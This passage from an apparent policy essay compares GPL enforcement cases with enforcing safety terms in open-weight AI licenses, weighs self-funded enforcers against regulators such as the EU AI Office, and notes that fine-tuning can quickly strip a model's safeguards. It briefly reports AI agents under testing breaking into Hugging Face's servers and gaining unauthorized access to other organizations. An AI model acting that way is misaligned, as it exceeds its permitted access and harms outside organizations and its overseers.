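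Software Freedom Conservancy's *VMware Suit Concludes in Germany* (2019) still finds some success in the case, because VMware announced that it would remove the Linux code. Removing the code satisfies the license, but users got no new source code, and the product was already near the end of its life. The Conservancy suspects that Patrick McHardy's profit-seeking claims had made German judges wary of GPL enforcement.

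The largest known awards in these cases went to a company, not a foundation. Entr'ouvert, a French cooperative owned by its 19 employees, wrote a login program called LASSO and offered it free under the GPL or for a fee under a commercial license. Orange, the telecom company, built LASSO into an identity system that it sold to the French government for a public-services website. Entr'ouvert sued Orange in April 2011.

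Cour d'appel de Paris' *Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024) describes what happened next. In 2013, a judge appointed a technical expert, who took more than four years to report. The website closed in 2016, before the expert reported. In 2019, a Paris court rejected the case, holding that Entr'ouvert could not sue for copyright infringement over a broken license term, and ordered Entr'ouvert to pay Orange and its subsidiary €7,000 each. The appeals court agreed about copyright in 2021 but awarded Entr'ouvert €150,000 because Orange had exploited its work without paying. France's highest civil court revived the copyright claim in 2022. On February 14, 2024, the appeals court found infringement and awarded Entr'ouvert, which had asked for €4 million, €800,000 in damages and €60,000 in legal costs.

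Copyright gave Entr'ouvert two advantages over a contract claim. Before suing, it used a special French procedure to seize evidence at Orange's headquarters. The 2022 ruling noted that someone suing only for breach of contract cannot have the disputed goods and equipment seized, and can usually recover only foreseeable losses. An AI foundation would lose both advantages in France if copyright did not cover model weights. The court could estimate Entr'ouvert's loss from the prices it had quoted for commercial licenses, much as in *Artifex*.

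Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024) welcomes the result but criticizes the judges for treating the GPL as a promise to provide software free of charge, when the license allows people to sell it. If judges can misread one of the best-known software licenses after 13 years of litigation, they are likely to interpret a new AI license with vague terms in ways its drafters did not intend.

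Results like the award against Orange encouraged Vendrov and Kozak. Most of the other results were private settlements, orders to pay expenses, or awards against companies that had stopped defending themselves, and Ballhausen said in 2016 that no German court had awarded damages in a case of this kind. The GPL's record is good evidence that a credible enforcer can get companies to negotiate, but much weaker evidence that courts will punish them.

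### Compliance before money

*The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*, which the FSF and Software Freedom Conservancy published on October 1, 2015, makes compliance the main goal of enforcement and legal action the last resort. It is based on principles that community leaders first drew up in 2001, and Welte's project also endorsed it. Enforcers should confirm a violation before accusing anyone, and should normally start in private, because most violations are mistakes and a public accusation often leads to a long lawsuit. First-time violators who promptly fix the problem should get their rights back.

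The principles allow enforcers to charge for their time but not to put financial gain first. They also forbid taking money to ignore a violation or accept an incomplete fix. Kühn long opposed charging anything, until a colleague asked who should pay for enforcement if violators didn't. The donors were mostly people and companies that already complied. Kühn also came to accept that if violators only had to do what the license already required, they would wait until someone caught them.

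These principles would suit an AI foundation in most respects, except for starting enforcement in private. A foundation that kept quiet about a dangerous model for months to preserve goodwill would put other people at risk. The principles are also voluntary and, by their own description, not strict rules, and nobody has the power to punish an enforcer who ignores them.

### Hundreds of violations and a small staff

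GPL violations far outnumber enforcers. The technical director of the Software Freedom Law Center, which represented the FSF and the BusyBox developers, was finding about one new violator a day, according to Linux Today's *SFLC tech director finds one new GPL violator every day*. The Conservancy's backlog has exceeded 100 violations since 2007 and had passed 300 by 2014.

The Conservancy's resources are modest. It planned for a single employee in 2011, and a year later it was looking after 27 software projects, with enforcement only third on its list of major activities. In 2021, Kühn called the work "grossly underfunded". A fundraiser in the summer of 2026 met its goal of $250,007, which the Conservancy is using partly to hire a full-time litigator. Its year-end appeal, which is meant to fund all its work, seeks $468,014. Linux Magazine's *The FSF Compliance Lab Doubles* reported that the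 FSF's compliance lab had doubled its staff, but named only two people.

Most companies that violate open-source licenses can expect to get away with it. In 2020, the Software Freedom Conservancy reported "almost universal failure in compliance" among makers of internet-connected devices. In the Conservancy's *New Copyleft Strategy Launched with ARDC Grant*, Kühn recalls hoping that awareness of the GPL would lead companies to comply on their own, and admits, "We were simply wrong about that." In negotiations, the companies' attitude was almost always that the Conservancy should go ahead and sue.

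The Software Freedom Conservancy's newest campaign avoids the courts for now. The 3D printer maker Bambu Lab based its printing software on a program under the Affero GPL but kept one component secret. It also pressed a developer, Paweł Jarczak, to take down a modified program that worked with its printers. In May 2026, the Conservancy announced that volunteers would write a replacement for the secret component, because this would be faster than legal action (*Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations*, 2026). It also republished Jarczak's program. According to Notebookcheck's *Bambu Lab backtracks after SFC accuses company of AGPL violations*, Bambu Lab then backed down from its legal pressure on Jarczak.

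An AI foundation would have no equivalent tactic. Volunteers can write missing code and share it with everyone who needs it, but they can't add missing safeguards to a model on someone else's computer.

### How far does the comparison with AI safety hold?

GPL enforcers mostly ask for the source code, which they can check by trying to build the program. Even this can be laborious, as it was with Vizio, but both sides know what counts as compliance. The table compares the duty to provide source code with the duties in the hypothetical AI license.

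| Duty | Can an outsider check it? | Does late compliance repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Provide source code (GPL) | Yes, by building the program | Mostly, unless the product is obsolete |
| Pass on the AI license's terms | Yes, if the model is public | Partly, because earlier recipients may never see them |
| Keep the safeguards | Partly, by testing a public product | Only for later users |
| Avoid forbidden uses | Rarely | No |
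| Report serious incidents | Rarely, since outsiders may not know there was one | Partly, because others can still learn from a late report |

The last column probably shows the most important difference. A router owner who gets the source code two years late loses two years of tinkering but can then do everything the license promised. If a deployer removes the safeguards and someone uses the model to plan an attack, restoring them two years later does nothing for the victims. The FSF could spend five years in patient talks with Cisco, but an AI foundation often couldn't wait that long, so it would need the quick injunctions that open-source groups have generally tried to avoid.

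GPL violators also tend to sell products. Anyone can buy a router, extract its software and keep it as evidence. Deployers A, B and C might offer a public product that the foundation could test, but Deployer D sells nothing. If A, B and C run the model on their own servers, the foundation would see only the model's answers.

The GPL's enforcers also have a firmer legal basis than the hypothetical licensor would. Defendants sometimes dispute the details, as when Orange denied that LASSO was original enough for copyright, but nobody seriously doubts that copyright can cover a program written by people. Sitecom's argument failed for that reason, but a similar argument from Deployer B might succeed because copyright may not cover model weights. If a court did recognize copyright in the weights, the licensor would have much less trouble than Hellwig showing which part was its own, because a single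 developer usually trains the whole model.

Finally, a company can comply with the GPL by removing the licensed code, as VMware did. This usually satisfies the copyright holder. A deployer could likewise end a dispute by switching to an equally capable model under the MIT license and using it in the same dangerous way, so the foundation's enforcement would not have made anyone safer.

### Companies that comply without a lawsuit

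The best argument for copying the GPL is that it works mostly without lawsuits. Large companies have lawyers who read licenses, and business customers may refuse to buy a product that could get them sued. Investors often check for similar risks before they buy a company. After the Conservancy sued Vizio, and before any court had ruled, Neuburger (2021) advised businesses to review their open-source compliance programs in *GPL Open Source Litigation Could Open the Door to Other Suits*.

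Contracts can pass this pressure along a supply chain. Verizon once avoided an enforcement action because a supplier had promised to cover any liability for open-source software in a device. Rulings like the one against Fantec give resellers a reason to ask for such promises, and a large buyer like Cisco can insist on proper licensing from manufacturers that foundations could not easily sue.

The same could happen with AI. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool might ask the seller to show that its modified model still passes the license's safety test, and an insurer might ask the hospital for the same evidence. Neither would need to know whether copyright covers model weights, since even a small risk of being sued may be enough reason to ask. A reader of Vendrov and Kozak's post suggested that even a license with no effective enforcement would help a little by putting a safety reminder at the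 top of every code repository.

This pressure works best on duties that are easy to meet and document. The Conservancy complains that license compliance has become a multimillion-dollar industry that consistently neglects the GPL's central requirement, which is to provide complete source code with the scripts to build and install it. An AI license could similarly lead companies to display the right notices and file the right forms while doing little about misuse. A measurable safety test would be harder to reduce to paperwork, though companies might still game it.

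The threat also has to be believable. BusyBox's developers could frighten companies they had not sued because their copyright was sound and they had already sued 14 others. An AI foundation would probably need to win a contested case before corporate lawyers took it as seriously. Its best first defendant would be a company like Deployer A that had clicked "accept", sold a public product and failed a test written into the license.

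## What happens when an enforcer lives on the money it collects?

Open-source enforcers have always been short of money, and a foundation that could keep what it collected from violators would not need donors. Schmit and Wagner's scheme leans toward this arrangement. In Undark, they describe a body that fines offenders as a "watchdog incentivized to ensure" ethical conduct, though they leave open who would run it. Economists have studied self-funding enforcers since the 1970s, mostly for criminal fines, and found that such enforcers can search too hard for violators when fines are high and too little when the harm is very large.

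### Why a bigger payment can backfire

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms investigate offenses, prosecute the offenders and keep the whole fine. A firm that lost its case would pay the defendant's legal expenses. They were worried about bribery, because a public inspector usually gains much less from reporting a violation than the violator loses, so both are better off if the violator bribes the inspector to ignore it. A firm that keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine.

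To see how large the payment should be, let *h* be the harm from a violation, *p* the probability that the enforcer catches the violator and wins, and *f* the payment. Someone who breaks the rule expects to pay *p* × *f* on average. This equals the harm if

*f* = *h* / *p*.

If a breach causes $10 million in harm and the enforcer catches 5% of violators, the payment should be $200 million. A deployer that stood to gain $4 million from the breach would then face an expected payment of $10 million. This assumes that deployers weigh the odds calmly and could pay $200 million. Under a license, the rule against contractual penalties would be another obstacle, because US courts compare the agreed payment with the anticipated loss, not with that loss divided by the odds of detection.

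A high payment is meant to deter violations with less searching. A payment of $20 million would deter just as well if the enforcer caught half of all violators, but catching that many would cost far more. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) showed that this approach fails when a private enforcer keeps the money, because the high payment gives it a reason to search more.

Suppose the enforcer could raise the probability that a violator pays from 5% to 15% by spending another $12 million per violation. A public agency could decline, because a 5% chance of paying $200 million already deters enough. A private enforcer would expect to collect another $20 million, so it would spend the $12 million. Deployers would then expect to pay $30 million for causing $10 million in harm, and some would give up uses worth more than the harm they caused.

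Cutting the payment doesn't solve the problem. At a 15% probability, the formula sets the payment at about $67 million. With a payment that low, the extra searching would bring in less than $7 million, so the enforcer would stop doing it. The probability would then fall back to 5%, and deployers would expect to pay only about $3.3 million. No payment produces the right result in this example, because the probability changes with the payment. If the enforcer could adjust its searching in smaller steps, some payment would come closer. But Landes and Posner found that even the best available payment would lead to more searching and a greater total loss to society than ideal public enforcement. They stressed that real public agencies may fall well short of that ideal.

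Their model also explains why most countries leave contracts to private enforcement. The victim of a broken contract normally knows who broke it, so *p* is close to one, *f* can equal *h*, and nobody needs to spend much on searching. An open-weight license is a contract in form, but Deployer D, the anonymous user, is as hard to find as a burglar, whose victim usually doesn't know who he is. The usual case for private enforcement of contracts therefore doesn't apply to the breaches that matter most for safety.

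### Why a very large harm can go unpunished

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, identified the opposite problem, that a private enforcer may enforce too little. It has to cover its costs from the fines it collects, but violators can't pay more than they own, and people who obey the rule pay nothing. When a violation is very harmful, society wants to deter nearly everyone, which takes a lot of enforcement and leaves few people to fine.

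In Polinsky's numerical example, everyone has the same wealth, the fine takes all of it, and people's gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between zero and that amount. Among 1,000 such people, if the enforcer catches half of all violators, 500 break the rule and 250 pay. If it catches three quarters, 250 break the rule and about 188 pay. If it would catch every violator, nobody breaks the rule and it collects nothing.

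An enforcer without competitors stops early because deterring violations reduces its income. With the costs in Polinsky's example, it catches 37.5% of violators, however much harm they do. Even an unlimited bounty for each violator would only raise this to nearly 50%. Competing enforcers would catch 75%, because new firms would keep joining as long as there was a profit to make. An ideal public agency would increase enforcement as the harm grew, until it deterred everyone.

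A foundation named in a license would have no competing enforcers, because other organizations would have no right to sue under it. A later paper, *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, strengthens Polinsky's argument that intensive monitoring may be impossible to achieve if enforcers foresee that deterring violations will reduce their income.

Polinsky found private enforcement better in some cases. In a version of the example where public enforcement was the most expensive kind, a single private enforcer was best for fairly small harms, competing enforcers were best for medium ones, and the public agency was best for large ones despite its cost. If that pattern holds for AI, a self-funding foundation might be a sensible way to police labels and notices but a poor way to prevent catastrophes.

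### Which case would the foundation take?

Suppose a foundation finds that 1,000 small companies forgot to label their products as AI-generated, and that one anonymous deployer removed a model's safeguards. Each company would settle for $5,000, and each settlement would cost the foundation $500 to arrange. Pursuing the deployer would cost $2 million and bring in nothing.

| | 1,000 labeling breaches | One anonymous deployer |
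|---|---|---|
| Money collected | $5 million | $0 |
| Cost of enforcement | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Result for the foundation | $4.5 million gain | $2 million loss |

A foundation that lives on its recoveries will take the labeling cases, even if the anonymous deployer is far more dangerous. The best argument for letting it keep the money is that its directors could spend $2 million of the proceeds pursuing the anonymous deployer and still have $2.5 million left. But they would have to choose a sure loss every year, while their employees' salaries depended on the labeling cases.

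The income would also depend on companies continuing to break the rules. If 900 of the 1,000 companies labeled their products correctly the next year, the foundation's gain would drop to $450,000. If all of them did, the foundation would gain nothing. It would so have a financial reason to look for smaller and smaller mistakes and not to publish a clear guide to labeling.

The small companies would also be attractive targets because many would pay even if they had a good defense. Hiring a lawyer to contest the claim would cost more than $5,000. One reader of *How to troll for good*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Schmit and Wagner's idea, feared that an enforcer modeled on patent trolls would kill startups while the technology giants were "invincible".

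Landes and Posner describe two further problems that a license foundation would share. The first is that rules almost always forbid more than intended, because nobody can foresee every case. Public agencies often ignore harmless violations, as the police do with minor traffic offenses, but a profit-seeking enforcer pursues any violation that pays. The ban on medical advice in Open RAIL-M could cover a harmless first-aid app as well as a dangerous fake doctor, and the foundation would find the app's owner more easily.

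The second problem is that an enforcer paid for completed violations may prefer to wait for one instead of preventing it. If the foundation learned that a company was about to release a model without its safeguards, a phone call might stop the release but would earn the foundation nothing. If it waited a week, until after the release, the company would owe $1 million.

Landes and Posner saw no good reason to expect private enforcers to abuse their position more often than public ones. But for centuries England paid private citizens for convicting criminals, and in the 1750s a London gang led by Stephen McDaniel lured young men into robberies to collect the rewards. A license foundation could similarly write vague terms and then charge companies for misunderstanding them.

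### Patrick McHardy and the German penalty system

The clearest example from open-source licensing is Patrick McHardy, who once chaired the core team of Netfilter, the part of Linux that controls network traffic. According to *Patrick McHardy and copyright profiteering* (Meeker, 2017), he seems to have written well under 0.25% of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That was still enough for him to make claims against companies that shipped Linux without following its license, the GPL.

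German law made these claims unusually profitable. A company accused of infringing copyright can avoid an injunction by signing a declaration that it will stop and will pay the claimant a penalty if it infringes again. If it refuses, the claimant can ask for an injunction, which a German court may grant within hours (IPKat, 2019). Courts can fine a company up to €250,000 each time it violates an injunction, but those fines go to the state.

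McHardy asked companies to sign. In *Opposing the Monetization of Linux*, von Welser says a typical campaign of this sort has three stages. He represented one of McHardy's targets, so his account is not neutral.

1. The company gets a letter about one obvious breach, such as missing source code. Fixing it is easy, so the company signs the declaration and expects to hear no more about it.
2. The claimant reports a second breach. German case law requires a stronger promise after a repeat violation, so the company now agrees to a minimum penalty.
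3. The claimant alleges many more breaches, often on unusual readings of the license. One example is an offer of source code that fails to state that it is valid for three years. Demands of tens of thousands of euros per breach are common.

By the third stage it no longer matters whether the claimant wrote the code, because the company has promised to follow the whole license. Von Welser suggests that a claimant might also notice several breaches at the start but mention only one, saving the rest until the company has agreed to pay for them. The Software Freedom Conservancy instead checks the whole product at the outset.

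It is unclear how much McHardy made. In *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing*, Welte (2018) relays the defendant's claims that McHardy had acted in more than 38 cases, demanded €1.8 million in one and received over €2 million in total. The court did not assess these figures. A summary by the law firm CMS, *McHardy withdraws injunction request*, adds that McHardy had given a sworn statement on the matter and that the judges did not want to rule on it. Meeker cites reports of more than 50 targets but could not verify them from public sources.

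The defendant in that case, Geniatech Europe, sold satellite television receivers. In 2017 McHardy bought one and found that it came without source code. Geniatech corrected the problem but refused to sign the declaration or pay. McHardy obtained an injunction that barred the company even from linking to copies of Linux that didn't comply with the GPL. At the appeal hearing in Cologne on March 7, 2018, the judges doubted that McHardy was a joint author of Linux, which more than 15,000 people had edited, and said he hadn't shown which protected contributions were his. He withdrew his request, so the court issued no judgment that other companies could cite, and he had to pay the legal costs.

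Some of McHardy's targets were guilty. Geniatech's chief executive admitted past violations, and von Welser acknowledges that most companies had begun to improve their compliance after the first letter. A reader of Meeker's article objected that someone has to stop copyright violators and that the size of McHardy's contribution was irrelevant. Software Freedom Conservancy's *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* mentions that some people consider the Conservancy "too nice" because it doesn't try to maximize its income. The profit motive evidently got results, at least at first, but the money came mostly from what happened after a company had started to comply.

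### How the Linux community responded

Netfilter's core team suspended McHardy in 2016 after losing contact with him about his claims. The next year, more than 100 programmers, including Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, signed the *Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement*. They promised that a company that fixed a first violation within 30 days of receiving notice would permanently regain its license from them. The Software Freedom Conservancy welcomed the statement the same day in *Conservancy Applauds Linux Community's Promotion of Principled Copyleft Enforcement* (2017). However, the promise binds only the people who signed it, and McHardy is not among them.

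After persuasion failed, three current and former core team members sued McHardy in 2020. *Settlement with Patrick McHardy* (Neira Ayuso, 2022) announced that the case had settled, and the District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022) records the terms. Neither McHardy nor the three plaintiffs may enforce their rights in Linux or Netfilter without the consent of a majority of the active core team members who vote. If a majority has not agreed within two weeks, consent is treated as refused. The rule also covers penalties from declarations that companies had already signed. Most usefully, a company facing a claim can defend itself by pointing out that the team never consented, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone watching McHardy.

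The settlement came more than five years after McHardy's suspension. It excluded two court proceedings in Hamburg, and the plaintiffs paid the costs of the case. An AI foundation's founders could put a similar rule into the license from the start, when adding it would take almost no effort.

### Creative Commons image claims

Similar claims have arisen over photographs. Creative Commons licenses let people reuse a picture for free if they credit it properly. Under older versions, a mistake in the credit ended the permission automatically, and correcting the mistake did not restore it. Techdirt's *Beware The CopyLEFT Trolls* (2021) describes claimants who exploit widespread misunderstandings of these licenses.

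Attribution mistakes are easy to find. Boing Boing's *Rise of the copyleft predator* (2022), which draws on Cory Doctorow's reporting, includes an account from someone who had posted more than 28,000 photographs and constantly found incorrect credits. That person considered a missing credit "a minor annoyance", while a copyleft troll sees "a payday". Neither article estimates how much the claimants have collected, so they are better evidence that the tactic exists than of how common it is.

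Creative Commons addressed the problem in version 4.0 of its licenses, released in 2013. A user who corrects a breach within 30 days of discovering it regains the permission automatically. But the change did not apply to pictures already published under the old licenses, and claimants could still base claims on those pictures years later. An AI licensor would face the same difficulty if it discovered that its terms invited abuse only after thousands of people had accepted them.

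### Towns and police forces that keep the fines

There are better statistics on public bodies, because many American towns and police departments keep some of the fines they impose or the property they seize. Ferguson, Missouri, is the extreme case. The US Justice Department found in 2015 that the city expected fines and fees to supply $3.09 million of its $13.26 million in general revenue that year, and that officials routinely pressed the police to bring in more.

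Garrett and Wagner's *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009) tracked North Carolina counties to see whether their budgets affected traffic tickets. Tickets increased significantly in the year after a county's revenue fell, but did not decrease after its revenue rose. If the police had been ticketing only for safety, a fall in revenue should have made little difference.

Work that brings in no money can also suffer. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) found that police in US cities that relied more on fines and fees solved violent and property crimes significantly less often. The effect on solving violent crimes was clearer in smaller cities, where officers are less specialized and an hour spent on tickets is more likely to be taken from an investigation. This tradeoff resembles the choice between 1,000 labels and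 one dangerous deployer. Cities that depend on fines may differ from others in ways that also affect crime, but the result held up under several statistical methods.

The evidence is mixed. Makowsky and Stratmann's *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011) found that Massachusetts towns with budget problems wrote more tickets, and that the extra tickets reduced accidents and injuries. A greedy enforcer can therefore do some good if the violations that bring in money also hurt people. Speeding fits that description fairly well, but a missing AI label mostly doesn't, and the worst misuse of a model is likely to involve people who can't be found or can't pay.

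### Paying for enforcement in advance

Grants remove the foundation's reason to prefer profitable cases, because it receives the same amount whichever case it takes. But raising enough money is difficult. Software Freedom Conservancy's appeal in the summer of 2026 raised about an eighth of what it would cost to pursue the anonymous deployer in the example. Donors also influence the choice of cases. During that appeal, the Conservancy said new donations would go to its right-to-repair work and its dispute with the printer maker Bambu Lab. It is easier to raise money for a public fight with a well-known company than for a search for an anonymous deployer.

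Grants would also have to stay stable when the foundation won money. Baicker and Jacobson's *Finders Keepers* (2007) found that when US police seized more property, local governments took back part of the gain by cutting the police budget. A donor could similarly reduce its grant after a large settlement, which would make the foundation depend on settlements again. Fixing the grant for five years would help, but the donor couldn't stop paying during that time if the foundation performed badly.

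Membership fees could raise much more. If 200 large deployers each paid $25,000 a year, the foundation would have $5 million, enough to pursue the anonymous deployer and still have $3 million for other work. But it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to police. A member facing an investigation could threaten to leave and take others with it, and members might push for cases against nonmembers and small competitors. The Conservancy lost corporate funding while it was supporting the lawsuit against VMware, and then sought about 750 individual supporters, who would together give some $90,000 a year, to maintain its basic services. The timing doesn't prove that sponsors left because of the lawsuit, but a foundation funded by AI companies should expect some of them to withdraw over a case they dislike.

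A license could make the fee compulsory for large deployers and fix the amount for several years, so that no member could punish the foundation by leaving. This would weaken the members' influence but discourage some companies from using the model. Many regulators are also funded by industry fees, but a company can't escape a regulator's fee by downloading a different model.

### Taking the profit out of recoveries

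The foundation could also collect money without keeping it. Welte thinks that if large penalties are necessary, the enforcer should demand them openly and donate the proceeds to free-software organizations. An AI foundation could pay its recoveries into a separate fund for victims or safety research, run by different trustees. The fund might reimburse the reasonable cost of each case, including cases that brought in nothing, so that settlements over labeling could help pay for the search for a dangerous deployer.

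Letting the foundation keep only part of what it collects would bring back the bribery problem that worried Becker and Stigler. Landes and Posner point out that if an enforcer must hand over part of a fine, it and the violator can both gain from a private deal. Suppose a deployer owes $1 million, with $200,000 going to the foundation and the rest to the fund. The deployer could offer the foundation a $500,000 consulting contract to drop the claim. The deployer would save $500,000, the foundation would gain an extra $300,000, and the fund would lose $800,000. The foundation would therefore need a ban on side payments from deployers and an auditor who could see every settlement.

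A simpler option is to cap how much the foundation keeps. When Landes and Posner wrote, the US government paid tax informers at most 10% of the additional taxes it collected because of their tips. They saw this low limit, like the limited budgets of public agencies, as a way to prevent excessive enforcement. A foundation's rules could similarly let recoveries cover no more than a fifth of its budget, with any excess going to the separate fund. This doesn't have to limit what the deployer pays. Capping the deployer's payment would also make abusive claims less attractive, but a large company could treat a $50,000 maximum as a cheap permit to violate the license.

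### Rules about which cases to bring

A 30-day period to fix a breach would have eliminated most of the income in the labeling example, since the 1,000 companies could have added the label and paid nothing. The drawback is that a first violation goes unpenalized if the company fixes it in time. That may be tolerable when a company is only late with source code, but an AI license should not offer this period for breaches that nobody can repair, such as knowingly publishing a version of the model without its safeguards against biological weapons. It should also allow much less than 30 days for failing to report a serious incident.

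Published criteria would make it harder for the foundation to favor easy, profitable cases unnoticed. It could promise to rank complaints by likely harm and the number of people affected, and report each year how many cases of each type it opened, what they cost and what they brought in. An outsider could then see if it had spent 90% of its time on labeling cases. But deployers would also learn which breaches the foundation was likely to ignore. The foundation would also have to keep confidential settlements rare, even though companies often settle faster if nobody finds out.

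Netfilter's voting rule is a good model for outside review, with a few changes. Netfilter's reviewers were programmers who knew the code and wanted companies to keep using it. An AI foundation would need a panel that included neither its own staff nor the deployers' competitors, and would have to pay the panel from money that didn't depend on the panel's decisions. Schmit and Wagner would make their enforcer accountable to the community of AI developers, which would give many potential defendants a say in who gets sued.

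Review also takes time. A two-week wait is reasonable when a router ships without its source code but dangerous when someone is distributing a model stripped of its safeguards. The foundation could be allowed to seek an emergency injunction immediately, provided it asked for no money until the panel had approved the case.

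## What can a regulator do that a license enforcer cannot?

A regulator gets its powers from statute, so it doesn't need a deployer's consent or a copyright in the weights. For large AI models, the most developed example is the European Union's AI Act of June 2024. Part of the Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part through its AI Office. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the duties began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2, 2026.

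### Rules for the developer

The EU AI Act covers providers in any country, whether or not they charge for the model, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers don't have to agree to the Act's terms to be bound by them. Their basic duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*, are to document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

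Providers of the most powerful models have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also attack its own model to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

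A license imposes none of this on the developer, because it is the deployer who makes promises to the developer. If Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody could have sued Moonshot for breaking the K3 license. A developer could add promises of its own, but it would decide how demanding they were. This gap is serious because nobody may get another real chance to prevent a catastrophe once the weights of a very dangerous model are public, as the founder of the web software Drupal argues in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

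Licenses for open weights also don't cover closed models, and the strongest models are closed. The provider of a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it, so it hardly needs a foundation to police its users. But the provider lacks an outsider who can make it behave responsibly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them, so there was no deployer to hold to a license.

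### Why deployers can walk away from a safety license

A licensor can forgive a breach or release its next model on weaker terms, as Meta did when it put Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. A ban on waivers would protect the foundation's claims over models already released, but it wouldn't make the developer use the same license again. A regulator may also decide not to enforce a rule, but the company it regulates can't repeal the rule.

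Deployers can also avoid the hypothetical safety license by choosing a different model. Suppose two open-weight models are equally good, but one has the MIT license and the other has the safety license, which requires deployers to test the model, keep records and report incidents. This work would cost a deployer $60,000 a year. A careful company would do much of it anyway, so the safety license adds little to its costs. A company that planned to skip the work saves $60,000 a year by choosing the MIT model. The deployers whose behavior most needs to change are therefore the most likely to avoid the safety license.

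Enforcing a restrictive license gives users more reason to switch to a model with a permissive one. With every lawsuit, company lawyers are reminded of a legal risk they could avoid by switching, and an alternative is usually available because most popular open-weight models already have permissive licenses. A developer that sees its users leave has a reason to soften its terms.

Careless deployers might keep using a model with a safety license if it were clearly better than the permissively licensed ones, but competitors might catch up within months. They might also stay if all the leading developers adopted similar terms, but a single holdout with a good model would give them an alternative. A statute avoids this problem by applying the same rule to models under either kind of license. A company could still escape the AI Act by leaving the European market, but it would give up much more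 than it would by switching models.

### How the Act treats open weights and modified models

The Act exempts providers of some open-weight models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and information for companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission, a provider outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model, and use a free and open-source license that allows people to use, change and share it "without monetisation". Moonshot's demand that large hosts sign a commercial agreement would probably disqualify its model. A long list of forbidden uses might also put the exemption in doubt, which would give developers another reason to avoid safety terms.

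The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a very powerful model must therefore assess and reduce its dangers as if the model were closed.

The Act is much weaker on people who modify a model. In the Commission's view, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, someone who modified the model would have to use more than 10²⁵ to count as a provider, and even then would only have to document the changes and the new training data. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, and MacCarthy reports that it sometimes takes only minutes.

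A company could therefore strip a model of its safeguards and sell the result without taking on a provider's duties. Other parts of the Act might still apply, such as the ban on manipulative systems and the duty to label deepfakes, but they don't create a general duty to keep the original safeguards. The one-third rule comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view.

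The hypothetical license would be stricter than the Act here, because it requires every deployer to keep the safeguards no matter how little computing power it takes to remove them. Regulators have reasons to hesitate to do the same. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that people who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, so one set of duties is unlikely to suit them all. Some modifiers know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of their changes. But the original developer can't foresee every change either, so rules for original developers alone may fail. The paper recommends first requiring those developers to reduce the risks of later modification, then adding targeted duties for modifiers who can still make a model unacceptably dangerous.

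### Demanding answers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three other organizations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

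A foundation that finds a company's answers insufficient can write another letter. It could demand documents in a US lawsuit, but it must first know enough to file one. A license could include a right to audit, though the foundation might have to sue to enforce it. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving an incomplete or misleading reply, without proving that the provider broke any other rule.

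Employees are another source of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A foundation could copy both fairly cheaply, but it would have no power to demand the company's records after receiving a tip.

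The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can use its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC did not have to show that the companies had caused it a financial loss, whereas LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, must prove its own loss before a court will consider the attack.

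### Looking inside

The European Commission can also examine a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it ask for the weights, the source code and the systems that host the model. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can make the provider turn off logging so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators ran. If it hires outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

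A foundation can test the published version of an open-weight model without such powers, because it can download the file. It would need them to find out how the developer trained the model, the results of its internal tests, or whether it has a more dangerous unreleased version. It would also need them to inspect a modified model on a deployer's private servers. The Commission's access powers don't help much there, because they apply to providers and most people who modify a model don't count as providers.

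### Fines that are meant to deter

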